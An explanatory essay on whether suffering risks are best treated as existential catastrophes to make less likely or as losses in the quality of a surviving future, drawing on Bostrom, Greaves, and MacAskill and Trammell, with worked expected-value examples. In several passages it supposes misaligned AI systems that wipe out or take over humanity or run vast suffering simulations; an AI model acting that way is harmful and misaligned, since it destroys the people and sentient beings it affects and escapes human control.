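# Whether s-risks are better modelled as catastrophes to make less likely or as losses in the quality of the long-run future

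## S-risks, existential risks and technological maturity

S-risks, or suffering risks, are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. They are a topic within longtermism, the view that people today should give great weight to how the long-run future goes, because most of the beings they can affect may live then. A civilisation that settled other star systems, or ran large numbers of digital minds, could contain far more sentient beings than have ever lived on Earth. If many of them led miserable lives, their total suffering would far exceed all the suffering of the past. Almost everyone who thinks about the long-run future agrees that this would be terrible, but they disagree about whether to class it as a catastrophe, alongside human extinction, or as one of the ways in which a surviving civilisation can turn out worse than it might have.

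The term "s-risk" dates from the 2010s. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor credit it mainly to a 2013 essay by Brian Tomasik, who writes about the suffering of humans, animals and possible digital minds. The Center, formerly the Foundational Research Institute, is a research group that focuses on s-risks.

*Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* (DiGiovanni, 2023) sorts the ways suffering on this scale could come about into three types. Incidental s-risks are side effects of some other project. For example, a civilisation might run detailed simulations of evolution, or use digital minds for huge computations, without asking whether those minds suffer. Agential s-risks involve someone who intends harm, such as a malevolent or vengeful ruler with powerful technology. Natural s-risks arise without anyone causing them,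 like the suffering of wild animals, which few people try to prevent. The nearest historical precedent for s-risks is probably factory farming. Meat producers have killed at least 10 billion land animals every year since 1970, and about 70 billion in 2020, though hardly any of the people involved wanted an animal to suffer.

### Two definitions of s-risk

The original version of Althaus and Gloor's article defined an s-risk as a risk of suffering that would vastly exceed all the suffering on Earth so far. Max Daniel, who worked at the same institute, gave a similar definition in a talk at a conference of effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good). His definition also required the suffering to be severe. The talk is available as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017).

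The Center later began measuring s-risks against future suffering. Its current definition is "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts", where an amount is significant if it is large relative to expected future suffering. Expected suffering is the average over all the ways the future might go, each weighted by its probability. The average includes only "action-relevant" suffering, by which DiGiovanni means suffering that Earth-originating intelligent life may be able to influence. Without this restriction, suffering in galaxies that nobody from Earth can reach might be so vast that nothing humans did would count as significant.

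A simple calculation shows how much the two definitions can differ. Let one unit be all the suffering on Earth to date. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the future contains a billion units, and otherwise it contains none. Expected future suffering is then ten million units. An event that added a thousand units would cause a thousand times as much suffering as there has been on Earth to date, so it would be an s-risk in the original sense. But it would add only one ten-thousandth of expected future suffering, which is probably too little to make it an s-risk in the later sense.

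As for when and why the Center made the change, Aird (2020), in *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes*, notes that it was still repeating the original definition in December 2019, with a warning that an update might follow. Gloor explained the update in a comment on Aird's post. His first reason was how the old definition sounded. Taken literally, it made an s-risk of a galaxy-wide utopia whose inhabitants get a headache now and then, because enough headaches add up to more suffering than the Earth has seen. Calling that future an s-risk suggested that somebody ought to prevent it, which the Center had never meant, and readers told its staff that they found this off-putting. (Daniel's word "severe" would already have dealt with headaches, though not with agony that is rare in proportion and enormous in total.)

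Gloor's second reason was that if the label covers things that even a committed opponent of suffering would not think worth working on, people may conclude that s-risks in general are unimportant. Under the new definition, an s-risk is unlikely to be too small to matter on most longtermist views. Gloor allowed that s-risks could still be negligible in practice if very bad futures are improbable enough or nobody can find a way to prevent them.

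The original definition is still used. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, explains s-risks by comparison with all past suffering on Earth, and adds that people generally also count mixed outcomes, where many fortunate lives exist alongside vast severe suffering. People still dispute which definition is better, but the central examples satisfy both, and both fit the phrase "suffering on an astronomical scale".

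Aird distinguishes a risk, which is the chance of a bad event, from a catastrophe, which is the event itself. Writers often use "s-risk" for both, but "suffering catastrophe" is the better name for the event or process that occurs if an s-risk comes true.

### Existential risk and its four classes

Existential risk is an older and better-known concept than s-risk, and the usual reference for it is the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines it as a risk of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. If such a risk comes true, the result is an existential catastrophe.

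The second half of the definition is the part that bears on s-risks, though extinction gets most of the attention. The loss has to be permanent, so a dark age that ends after a thousand years is not an existential catastrophe, however many people it kills. It also has to be a loss of something desirable. Bostrom's 2002 definition referred only to "potential". The newer wording makes it plain that deciding whether a future is an existential catastrophe requires some view about what makes a future good.

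Bostrom uses the idea of technological maturity to classify the ways of losing that potential. A civilisation is technologically mature when its economic productivity and control over nature are close to the maximum feasible. It need not be wise or kind. A mature civilisation could do nearly anything that physics allows, including settling a large part of the reachable universe, so what it does with its power largely determines how valuable the future is. Bostrom's four classes depend on whether humanity reaches maturity and on what happens if it does.

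| Class | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | A pandemic kills everyone |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Civilisation collapses and never rebuilds an industrial economy |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches technological maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way | Humans hand the world over to machines that cannot feel anything |
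| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects, then permanently loses them | A mature and thriving civilisation destroys itself in a war |

Many of the suffering catastrophes in the literature would fit under flawed realization. One of Aird's examples, a stable world dictatorship that kept billions of people in slavery-like conditions generation after generation, would fit if it had mature technology. The world of unfeeling machines also fits, although it contains no suffering. A future belongs to this class because of the good it permanently lacks, so the class does not distinguish a future empty of value from one full of torment. Some suffering catastrophes also do not involve human survival. For example, an AI system might wipe out humanity and then run enormous numbers of simulations containing minds that suffer.

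### How bad, and for how many

Bostrom also places risks on a grid of scope and severity. Scope is the number of those affected, ranging from a single person to a region, the whole world, and all or almost all future generations, which he calls pan-generational. Severity is how badly each of them is affected, ranging from imperceptible to endurable to crushing. A fatal car crash is personal in scope and crushing in severity, while existential risks are both pan-generational and crushing.

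Daniel used this grid to introduce s-risks, and put them beyond that corner on both axes. Their scope can be wider because they may threaten sentient life throughout the universe as well as humanity's descendants. They can also be more severe, since extinction removes everything valuable while a suffering catastrophe adds a great deal that is bad in itself. As an example of such severity, he gave hens in battery cages, whose lives many people think are so bad that it would be better not to create them. On this view, s-risks are the worst subclass of existential risks.

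In June 2019 the Center added a qualification to the text of the talk, using the example of a universe that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. Someone who thinks the happiness outweighs the suffering might regard this as humanity achieving its full potential, and so see a suffering catastrophe but not an existential one. Someone with a suffering-focused view, which gives preventing suffering priority over creating happiness, could see both.

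The grid leaves out probability, so it cannot show what anyone should work on. Daniel set out the argument that one should prevent the worst risks, that s-risks are the worst risks, and that one should therefore prevent s-risks. He rejected it because priorities also depend on how likely a risk is, how much anyone can do about it and how many people are already working on it.

### Expected value, on a scale from 0 to 1

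The usual way to combine badness with probability is to calculate expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. This requires a scale, and a convenient one gives extinction the value 0 and a best feasible future the value 1. A mediocre future might then be worth 0.2. A future dominated by suffering is worse than an empty one, so its value is below 0. The scale has no fixed bottom, and how far below 0 the worst futures lie is a moral question. Extinction is worth 0 only if it leaves nothing behind. If humans die out but suffering digital minds survive, the outcome is below 0.

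Take a civilisation that is certain to survive and has two possible futures. With probability 0.9 it gets a good future worth 0.8. With probability 0.1 it gets a future dominated by suffering, worth −0.5. The expected value is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.72 − 0.05 = 0.67.

Now suppose that some action cuts the probability of the bad future from 0.1 to 0.08, and that the good future becomes correspondingly more likely. The expected value rises to

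0.92 × 0.8 + 0.08 × (−0.5) = 0.736 − 0.04 = 0.696.

A different action might leave the probabilities unchanged but make the bad future less severe, raising its value from −0.5 to −0.24. The expected value is then 0.72 − 0.024, which is again 0.696, so the two actions are equally good in expected value.

These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Daniel argued that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. DiGiovanni, writing for the same organisation six years later, concedes that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. The two claims are compatible, since DiGiovanni's covers only the worst s-risks, but neither includes a figure that could be used in the calculation.

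The −0.5 is contestable in a different way, because it depends on what Althaus and Gloor call a normative exchange rate, the amount of happiness needed to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. Somebody with a suffering-focused view might score the same bad future at −10. The expected value of survival would then be 0.72 − 1, or −0.28, which is worse than extinction, even though the two futures and their probabilities are unchanged. Althaus and Gloor compare reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over possible futures, which are worth having only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is higher than one's exchange rate. They report that some prominent effective altruists have privately put that ratio at a million to one, treating extreme happiness and extreme suffering as equally weighty. Althaus and Gloor think it is above one, plausibly by quite a bit, but nowhere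 near a million.

Lexical moral views do not fit on the scale. On these views, no amount of happiness can make up for an increase in certain forms of suffering, so no finite negative number is the right score for a future that contains such suffering. Most of the debate about how to classify s-risks assumes a finite exchange rate between happiness and suffering, though people disagree widely about what it is.

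### The question

In the example, the civilisation survived whatever anyone did, so both actions improved the future given survival. But the first did so by making an outcome that most people would call a catastrophe less likely, and the second by making that outcome less terrible. The general question is whether an action that makes astronomical suffering less likely or less severe reduces the probability of catastrophe or improves the future given survival.

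There are three views of s-risks. On the probability view, they are catastrophes, and work on them makes catastrophe less likely. They therefore fall under Bostrom's "maxipok", the rule of thumb that one should maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. On the quality view, s-risks lower the expected value of the future given survival, and work on them raises it. In a model by William MacAskill and Philip Trammell, this means they affect "Flourishing" more than "Surviving". On the third view, s-risks need their own category because neither of the other views captures what is bad about them.

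## The case for treating s-risks as catastrophes to be made less likely

The probability view begins by comparing s-risks with human extinction. People try to prevent extinction largely because it would permanently take away a future that could have been very good. A future of permanent suffering would take away the same good future and put something terrible in its place. Anyone who sees extinction as a catastrophe to be made less likely seems to have even more reason to see such a future that way.

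The best-known statement of this view is Max Daniel's 2017 talk, transcribed as *Why S-risks are the worst existential risks, and how to prevent them*. Daniel said s-risks are "conceptually included" in existential risk, as a subclass distinct from extinction risks. According to an entry on the forum LessWrong, this is because astronomical suffering would permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential, and so meet Bostrom's original definition of an existential risk. The entry also describes s-risks as a useful reminder that some existential risks are frightening because they would cause bad experiences, though most are frightening because they would prevent good ones. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Hellish existential catastrophe* uses that term for an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential and also creates negative value on an astronomical scale.

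In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) call futures of negative value "the worst category of existential risks", and argue for this by analogy with individual lives. Many people think that some fates are worse than death. In one survey that Sotala and Gloor cite, most hospital patients with severe illness said that being incontinent, relying on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed were such fates. They concede that the patients were mostly guessing about conditions they had not experienced, but some people who do have such conditions choose euthanasia where the law allows it. Since death is not the worst outcome for a person, extinction may not be the worst outcome for a civilisation.

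Extending the analogy to a civilisation requires a way of adding up lives. Sotala and Gloor use a very simple one, counting a mostly happy life as +1, a mostly unhappy life as −1 and never existing as 0. If four billion people had happy lives and six billion had unhappy ones, the total would be minus two billion, which is worse than if nobody existed. This might be temporary, with later generations happy enough to make up for it. But the world could also get stuck, so that the total stayed negative even when summed over everyone who would ever live. Sotala and Gloor call this a pan-generational net suffering outcome. They think that classical utilitarians, who weigh happiness and suffering equally and might accept vast suffering if it brought greater happiness, would want to avoid this outcome under all circumstances.

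The probability view is at its most convincing for outcomes of this kind. (Vast suffering within a future that is good on balance is a harder case, and one of the main motives for giving s-risks a category of their own.)

Another reason to group the two kinds of catastrophe together is that the same event could cause either. Daniel's example is an AI system that maximises paperclip production with no regard for people, a standard illustration of how AI might cause human extinction. With only a few more assumptions, the system could cause suffering as well. It might run simulations containing sentient beings to learn more about making paperclips, or create sub-programs whose suffering guides their behaviour as pain guides an animal's. Preventing such a system from being built would prevent both extinction and suffering. Some measures mainly address extinction, though. In its notes for the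 talk, the Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of disaster shelters, which may make extinction less likely but do very little to change what survivors go on to do.

### From lost potential to maxipok

Whether s-risks count as existential risks matters because Bostrom's principle for dealing with existential risks, maxipok, would then apply to them. Suppose that a civilisation with mature technology falls permanently into a state dominated by suffering. Its potential for desirable development is gone, just as if everyone had died. Bostrom's category for this outcome is flawed realization, rather than extinction or stagnation, because the civilisation has reached technological maturity in a bad way that nobody can now repair. Flawed realizations are existential catastrophes, so preventing the suffering is already part of following maxipok.

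If the civilisation had started well and gone wrong later, that would be subsequent ruination, which is also an existential catastrophe, so the conclusion would be the same. The argument holds only if the outcome is permanent, whether through lock-in (an event that permanently fixes values, institutions or power) or in some other way.

Bostrom's main reason for accepting maxipok is the size of the stakes. He quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought most people see the greater difference between peace and the first war. He believed the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because the few thousand years of civilisation so far may be a tiny fraction of what would follow if humanity survived.

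Bostrom puts numbers on this. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there is room for at least 10¹⁶ more human lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, then has an expected value of

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives,

which is a hundred times the value of saving a million people. Estimates that include space settlement and digital minds are vastly higher.

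This calculation assumes that the catastrophe leaves nothing behind. Suppose instead that it left 10¹⁶ lives, each as bad as an ordinary life is good. The loss would be twice as large, and the same small reduction in risk would be worth 2 × 10⁸ lives. So if the stakes justify prioritizing the prevention of extinction, they justify giving higher priority to preventing suffering catastrophes, for an equal change in probability. This is probably the best argument for the probability view. It relies on Bostrom's simplifying assumptions that people's lives usually have significant positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place.

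Bostrom also argues from moral uncertainty. People today may be badly confused about what is valuable, so it makes sense to preserve humanity's ability to find out and to act on what it learns. Any existential catastrophe would end that ability. An irreversible descent into suffering would be an especially cruel way to lose it, because the mistake might become obvious only when nobody could correct it. Bostrom adds that unrestricted altruism is too scarce to spread over projects that merely feel good.

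Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Bostrom rejects maximin because nobody can rule out extinction, so a person who followed it would have to act as though extinction were coming anyway and might as well just enjoy the present. Someone who works on s-risks because of maxipok has to think that a suffering catastrophe is likely enough, and its probability easy enough to change, for their effort to do more good there than elsewhere, not just that it would be the worst outcome.

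As a guide to s-risks, maxipok has one obvious weakness, which is that it treats all existential catastrophes alike. Take a policy that cuts the probability of extinction by two percentage points but raises the probability of a suffering catastrophe by one. The probability of a good future goes up by one point, so maxipok favours the policy. If the good future is worth 0.8, extinction 0 and the suffering catastrophe −2, the change in expected value is

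0.01 × 0.8 + 0.01 × (−2) = −0.012,

so the policy does harm. Bostrom would not be surprised by this, as he calls maxipok a rule of thumb without absolute validity. He also says that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it preempted another that would have been worse. But a person who worries mainly about s-risks will run into this exception more often than a person who worries mainly about extinction. The rule works best if the futures that avoid catastrophe are all about equally good (roughly the claim known as Dichotomy) and the catastrophes are all about equally bad, and s-risks are a clear counterexample to the second condition.

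### How well suffering fits flawed realization

The argument also depends on whether Bostrom's flawed realization covers futures full of suffering. In his phrase "dismally and irremediably flawed", a flaw is irremediable if nobody can feasibly put it right afterwards, and dismal if it allows a civilisation to realise only a small part of the value it could otherwise have realised. A future worth −0.5 realises even less than a small part, so it meets the second condition, but so do an empty future and one worth 0.05. That condition measures how far a future falls short of its potential, and doesn't distinguish futures with negative value from those with little or none.

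Bostrom's two subclasses also centre on lost value more than suffering. In an unconsummated realization, humanity develops mature technology but never puts it to good use. His examples are a world run by machines without consciousness, one with much less consciousness than there could have been, one whose minds are far less happy than they could have been, and one whose minds are very happy but which lacks some other crucial ingredient of a good future. None of the four requires anyone to have a life worse than not existing. In an ephemeral realization, things go well at first but are bound to degenerate, for instance because humanity splits into warring factions or wastes its resources in a race to settle space. Bostrom describes this as a flash of value followed by "perpetual dusk or darkness". He mentions conflict, waste and decline but not torment, although the phrase leaves room for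 it.

Suffering does appear elsewhere in the paper. To show that some value judgements are uncontroversial, Bostrom describes a small population living miserably in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological capabilities lie unused. He thinks nearly everyone would agree that this is a dismally flawed realization, and an existential catastrophe if never reversed. In a note, he says that if helping suffering wild animals is an important value, a civilisation that matured in a way that failed to help them could also count as a flawed realization. That comes close to a natural s-risk, and it may be the best evidence in the text that an s-risk can belong to the class. But he presents the fault as a failure to help, and does not ask whether the animals' suffering could make the whole future worse than an empty one.

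Bostrom comes nearest to that question in his diagram of scope and severity, where he puts "hellish" in brackets beyond "crushing" on the severity axis and "cosmic" beyond "pan-generational" on the scope axis. In a note, he explains that some theories of value hold certain states to be much worse than death or nonexistence, so the severity axis could in principle be extended to include them. He then says that he will not explore these possibilities. Sotala and Gloor take the empty region of the diagram to imply that Bostrom still considers extinction the worst outcome. The note supports the weaker reading that he recognised there could be worse outcomes but set them aside.

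Bostrom's wording elsewhere helps the probability view. He defines existential risks as those with at least crushing severity and at least pan-generational scope, so risks that exceed either minimum are included too. Daniel was therefore justified in calling s-risks a subclass of existential risks, although he changed the meaning of "cosmic" scope. Bostrom used it for the destruction of the universe's potential to produce other intelligent or self-aware beings, within the region that events on Earth can affect, whereas Daniel meant suffering spread across a significant part of the universe. An event could easily destroy that potential without causing such widespread suffering, or cause the suffering without destroying the potential.

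Bostrom's treatment of moral uncertainty strengthens the case. Human extinction and permanent stagnation are matters of fact, but whether something is a flawed realization depends on what is valuable, which people may be unsure about. He proposes that if people know what will happen, and reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, they can count it as an existential risk. So somebody who can predict a future of mixed happiness and suffering may treat it as an existential risk even if they do not know how much happiness it takes to outweigh the suffering.

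These points support classing severe and permanent suffering catastrophes as existential catastrophes. But they provide no way to express how much worse than extinction such catastrophes are, because Bostrom's account of flawed realization focuses on missing value.

### A definition based on expected value

The word "potential" is a further difficulty. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, considers three things it might mean in her survey of definitions, *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023).

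Humanity's potential might mean the value of the best future still possible. But Greaves imagines a totalitarian world government that will very probably last until humanity dies out, with about a 1 per cent chance that somebody overthrows it. The best possible future is as good as before, since people might still escape and achieve it. On this reading humanity has lost no potential, yet the takeover surely ought to count as a catastrophe. The same would be true of a regime that tormented its subjects and had a 1 per cent chance of falling.

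"Potential" might also mean the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects this because what makes many events catastrophes is that nobody expects humanity to act well afterwards. The remaining option is that "potential" means expected value, and she thinks it less confusing to say so. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future.

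She states the test for a large loss as a formula. Leaving out the labels for the time and the person making the judgement, an event C passes if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X]).

V is the value of each way the world could go, and p is the set of probabilities that the evidence supports, so E[V, p] is the expected value of the world as things stand. p_C is the set of probabilities after supposing that C happens, so the left side is the expected value lost through C. X is humanity's immediate and painless extinction, so the bracket on the right is the expected value lost through X. Greaves calls this difference the value of humanity's future. Because it is a difference, it does not depend on where the zero of the scale lies. α is whatever fraction one considers large. She suggests that 90 per cent would do, and that 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

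The phrase "supposes that C happens" can be read in two ways. One is to update the probabilities as if one had learned that C was true, which philosophers call conditioning. On this reading, bad news can count as a catastrophe. In another of Greaves's cases, a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent, and the public later finds out. The discovery makes the future look far worse than people had hoped, but the damage was done when the dictators took over. Greaves therefore prefers counterfactual imaging, which means asking what would happen as a result of C itself. The choice matters particularly for incidental s-risks. If a civilisation found out that the software it had run for centuries could suffer, the discovery would be dreadful news, but the catastrophe would be the suffering, and the discovery might even be the first step towards stopping it.

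The example from the previous section shows how the formula works. It had a 0.9 chance of a future worth 0.8 and a 0.1 chance of one worth −0.5, so the expected value was 0.67. The table gives the loss from four possible events.

| Event | Expected value afterwards | Loss | Loss as a share of 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction | 0 | 0.67 | 100% |
| The future is certain to be mediocre | 0.2 | 0.47 | 70% |
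| The future is certain to be dominated by suffering | −0.5 | 1.17 | 175% |
| The same, with a 1% chance of escape to the good future | −0.487 | 1.157 | 173% |

The mediocre future is an existential catastrophe if α is 50 per cent, but not if α is 90 per cent. The future of suffering qualifies whatever α is, and the slim chance of escape makes almost no difference. A loss of more than 100 per cent means that the event is worse than extinction. Greaves's definition therefore supports the probability view better than Bostrom's does, because it doesn't require anyone to decide whether suffering counts as a small part of the attainable value.

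However, it has the same problem. Extinction and the suffering catastrophe both pass the threshold, so both are labelled "existential catastrophes", and the label does not record that one loss is 1.75 times as large as the other under the formula. Anyone who minimised the total probability of existential catastrophes would again be treating the two alike.

Greaves also discusses the opposite of an existential catastrophe, which Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt call an existential eucatastrophe. Such an event raises the expected value of humanity's future by an amount comparable to, or greater than, its existing level. In the example, an event that guaranteed the good future would raise expected value from 0.67 to 0.8, a gain of about 19 per cent, which is too small to qualify. It would be natural to say that this event had averted a catastrophe. If the two futures were equally likely to begin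 with, expected value would be 0.15, and guaranteeing the good future would add 0.65, more than four times as much. The event would then be a eucatastrophe, while the arrival of the bad future would still be a catastrophe. As Greaves says of a similar model, the same action can then reduce existential risk and increase existential hope. So the probability view is the more natural description when astronomical suffering is an unlikely departure from a good future, and it becomes less natural as the suffering becomes more likely.

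Requiring an existential catastrophe to be permanent excludes some cases of vast suffering. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them for their whole lives. They outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200, but they have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life is back to normal by 2200. The loss of expected value could be as great as in extinction, and without the permanence condition this would be an existential catastrophe. Greaves thinks it may be better to exclude such cases, mainly because they are unrealistic and the scenarios that worry people would depress welfare across the whole of the future. This judgement about where to focus attention does not make the sadist's victims matter less.

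### When the expected future is worse than extinction

The test depends on the assumption that premature extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves makes this assumption for simplicity and acknowledges that it is controversial. Some moral views give little or no weight to creating happy people. Others prioritise reducing suffering so strongly that extinction might not be bad at all, and some people believe that humans harm animals so much that early extinction would be an improvement. If extinction is not enormously bad, Greaves says, the definition will no longer pick out only very bad events, and one would need a different benchmark.

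The problem arises well before extinction becomes preferable. Suppose somebody scores the future of suffering at −7 instead of −0.5. The expected value of the civilisation's future is then 0.72 − 0.7, or 0.02. With α at 90 per cent, any event that permanently lowers expected value by more than 0.018 is an existential catastrophe. An event that raised the probability of the bad future from 10 to 10.3 per cent would lower expected value by 0.0234, and so would qualify. One could defend this, since the event wipes out all the expected value. But the catastrophe is then a rise of only 0.3 percentage points in the probability of suffering that may never happen.

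At the score of −10 from the previous section, which made the expected value −0.28, the test breaks down completely. The right side of the formula becomes

0.9 × (−0.28 − 0) = −0.252,

so an event qualifies as long as its "loss" is greater than −0.252. An event that changes nothing has a loss of 0, which is greater than −0.252, and therefore passes. So does an event that improves expected value by 0.2. Painless extinction, by contrast, has a loss of −0.28 and fails. On this person's values, the test would make a catastrophe of nearly everything except extinction and a few very large improvements. A requirement that the loss be permanent would keep out events that involve no loss at all, but even a tiny permanent loss would still count.

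Greaves leaves open how to repair this, because she expects the right benchmark to depend on why extinction is not bad. If the reason is the harm that humans do to animals, for example, she suggests measuring losses against the intrinsic value of human lives alone. For suffering-focused views, one could try a fixed benchmark, such as the gap between extinction and a best feasible future, which is 1 on this scale. With α at 50 per cent, the person who scores the bad future at −10 would then sensibly count a future certain to be dominated by suffering as a catastrophe, but not harmless events or painless extinction. However, anyone who thought that the future had an expected value of 0.4 would have to say that extinction was not an existential catastrophe, since it would lose less than half of the gap.

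Bostrom's definition avoids this problem. He counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even a relatively benign one, and says that an event need not be bad all things considered to qualify. Someone who scores the bad future at −10 can therefore agree with him about which events are existential catastrophes. But they cannot accept maxipok, because it would require them to work to prevent painless extinction when, on their values, extinction would raise expected value from −0.28 to 0. They would still have good reason to prevent suffering catastrophes, but that reason would not come from maxipok, which was supposed to provide it.

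## The case for treating s-risks as lowering the quality of the future

Someone who expects the future to be worse than extinction still has a reason to reduce the suffering it would contain if it happens. The quality view builds on this by separating the question of whether there will be a future from the question of how good it would be, and it treats s-risks as part of the second.

In a 2016 article for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor objected that Bostrom's early definition of existential risk lumps events that cause vast suffering together with events that end humanity or its prospects. They thought usage had made this worse, because people often wrote "existential risk" when they meant extinction, and so left out the quality of the future. One of their examples was the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which then described its subject as "human extinction-level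 risks". The forum essay *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* notes the same confusion.

Althaus and Gloor recommended work that improves the future's overall quality, rather than focusing only on ensuring that there is a future. In their lottery analogy, this means making sure that as few tickets as possible hold terrible surprises. Tomasik (2011) gives similar advice in *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, partly as a compromise. He expects space settlement to increase total suffering, but many people want humanity to spread through space. So he recommends trying to make an intergalactic future good if it happens, rather than opposing it.

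Althaus and Gloor argue that scenarios of astronomical suffering may together be likely enough to plan for, even if each one is too speculative on its own. For example, if ten independent scenarios each had a 1 per cent chance, the chance that at least one came true would be nearly 10 per cent, and people tend to underestimate probabilities of this kind. They also argue that avoiding the worst futures may be easier than reaching the best ones, since vast happiness without vast suffering requires a great deal to go right.

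In a note, they concede that work on survival and work on quality overlap. Greater global stability probably helps with both, and so does some AI safety research. But disaster shelters could make the future worse in expectation, even while making survival more likely, if the people who rebuilt civilisation had worse values than people today or got into worse arms races.

### Quality risks

Seven months earlier, *Some considerations for different ways to reduce x-risk* (Jacy, 2016), an Effective Altruism Forum post by Jacy Anthis, had drawn a similar line. Anthis divided existential risks along the two halves of Bostrom's definition, into those that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life and "quality risks", which would produce a very large civilisation that was not very good. He left readers to decide what "good" meant, but assumed they would agree that a civilisation with more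 suffering than happiness was not good. He quoted the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who had already pointed out in 2014 that humanity could waste its potential through poor quality of life as well as through a small population.

Anthis thought people moved too quickly from caring about the far future to working on extinction risk. He preferred widening people's moral circles, so that society takes account of the interests of all sentient beings. He described this as a way to increase "the expected value of the far future given we continue to exist", which is almost exactly the quantity that MacAskill and Trammell later called Flourishing. In *Brief Thoughts on the Prioritization of Quality Risks*, Anthis later returned to the case for putting such work ahead of reducing extinction risk.

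Jacy, though, still counted quality risks as existential risks. A commenter who knew of discussions at the Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, suggested that quality risks were the same as flawed realizations, perhaps with subsequent ruination added, and Jacy replied that he meant both. Someone who held the probability view could have accepted all of this and concluded only that the neglected half of existential risk deserved more work. MacAskill and Trammell went further and put s-risks outside the part of their model that represents existential catastrophe.

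### The SF model

*Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), a series of essays, argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives is about as important as making survival more likely. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell set out the argument formally in a supplement (reposted in full as MacAskill 2026).

The supplement measures the value of a future by how much better or worse Earth-originating intelligent life makes the universe. It sets aside everything before 2100, on the longtermist ground that nearly all the value at stake comes later. The expected value of the future then splits into two branches:

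EV(future) = P(survival) × EV(future | survival) + P(no survival) × EV(future | no survival).

The vertical bar means "given", and "survival" means survival this century. Extinction is worth 0 and a best feasible future is worth 1. In the first version of the model, humanity counts as surviving if nothing has happened by 2100 to lock it into a future worth 0. A future without survival is therefore worth 0 by definition, so the second branch contributes 0 whatever its probability.

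Civilisation could still end in a later century, so MacAskill and Trammell split the first branch again by whether civilisation also lasts much longer, such as for the next billion years. If nearly all value lies in the very distant future, histories that end early contribute almost nothing. The probability of surviving those later centuries still multiplies the value of every option, but they assume that nobody today can change it. It therefore does not affect which option is best, and they divide it out.

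A value of exactly 0 is still too strict a test of failure. A future controlled by a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with what people want, would almost certainly be worth slightly more or less than 0. Nearly all longtermist work, including work to prevent such a takeover, would then count as improving the future given survival. Under a relaxed definition, humanity fails to survive if something this century essentially guarantees a future of near-zero value. "Near-zero" means from −0.001 to 0.001 on a scale where 1 is the value of a future at the 99.99th centile of one's probability distribution over how good the future could be.

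The second branch is no longer exactly 0, but it is small enough to ignore. If the probability of failure is 20 per cent, it can add or subtract at most 0.2 × 0.001, which is 0.0002. This leaves

EV ≈ S × F.

Surviving (S) is the probability of avoiding a future of near-zero value this century. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future given survival this century and afterwards.

### Why a terrible future counts as survival

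A future dominated by suffering and worth −0.5 is 500 times further from 0 than the threshold allows, so it counts as a future in which humanity has "survived", and it lowers F. MacAskill confirms in a note that risks of astronomical suffering affect the value of the future given survival. MacAskill (2025) also places s-risks under Flourishing in *Introducing Better Futures*, the opening essay of the series.

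The formula S × F gives the wrong expected value if s-risks are counted as lowering S instead of F. The civilisation in the earlier example has a 0.9 chance of a future worth 0.8 and a 0.1 chance of one worth −0.5, so its expected value is 0.67. If the bad future counts as a failure to survive, S is 0.9 and F is 0.8, so S × F is 0.72. This is 0.05 too high because it leaves out the suffering in the bad future. If the bad future counts as survival, S is 1 and F is 0.67, which gives the correct value. The formula can leave out futures without survival only if they are worth roughly nothing.

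This gives the quality view an advantage over the probability view, which leaves out how much worse than extinction a suffering catastrophe could be. F is an average over futures, so it falls further when the suffering is worse or more likely. Vast suffering also lowers F in a future that is good on balance, by however much value the suffering removes, and nobody has to decide whether that loss is large enough to count as a catastrophe. Someone who holds the quality view can still work on making terrible futures less likely, since this raises F just as making them milder does.

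Treating s-risks this way leads to some odd uses of the word "survival". If an AI system killed everyone and then ran enormous numbers of suffering simulations, the model would count this as survival with a terrible outcome. MacAskill admits that the division can be unintuitive, because some AI takeovers and human coups count as failures to survive while others lower the value of survival. He and Trammell considered dividing futures by whether humans control them, but found that line very blurry. Some futures outside human control would also have a value that isn't close to zero, so the calculation would still have to include them. They could not think of a better division, and this one at least counts the classic AI takeover, in which essentially all value is lost, as a failure to survive.

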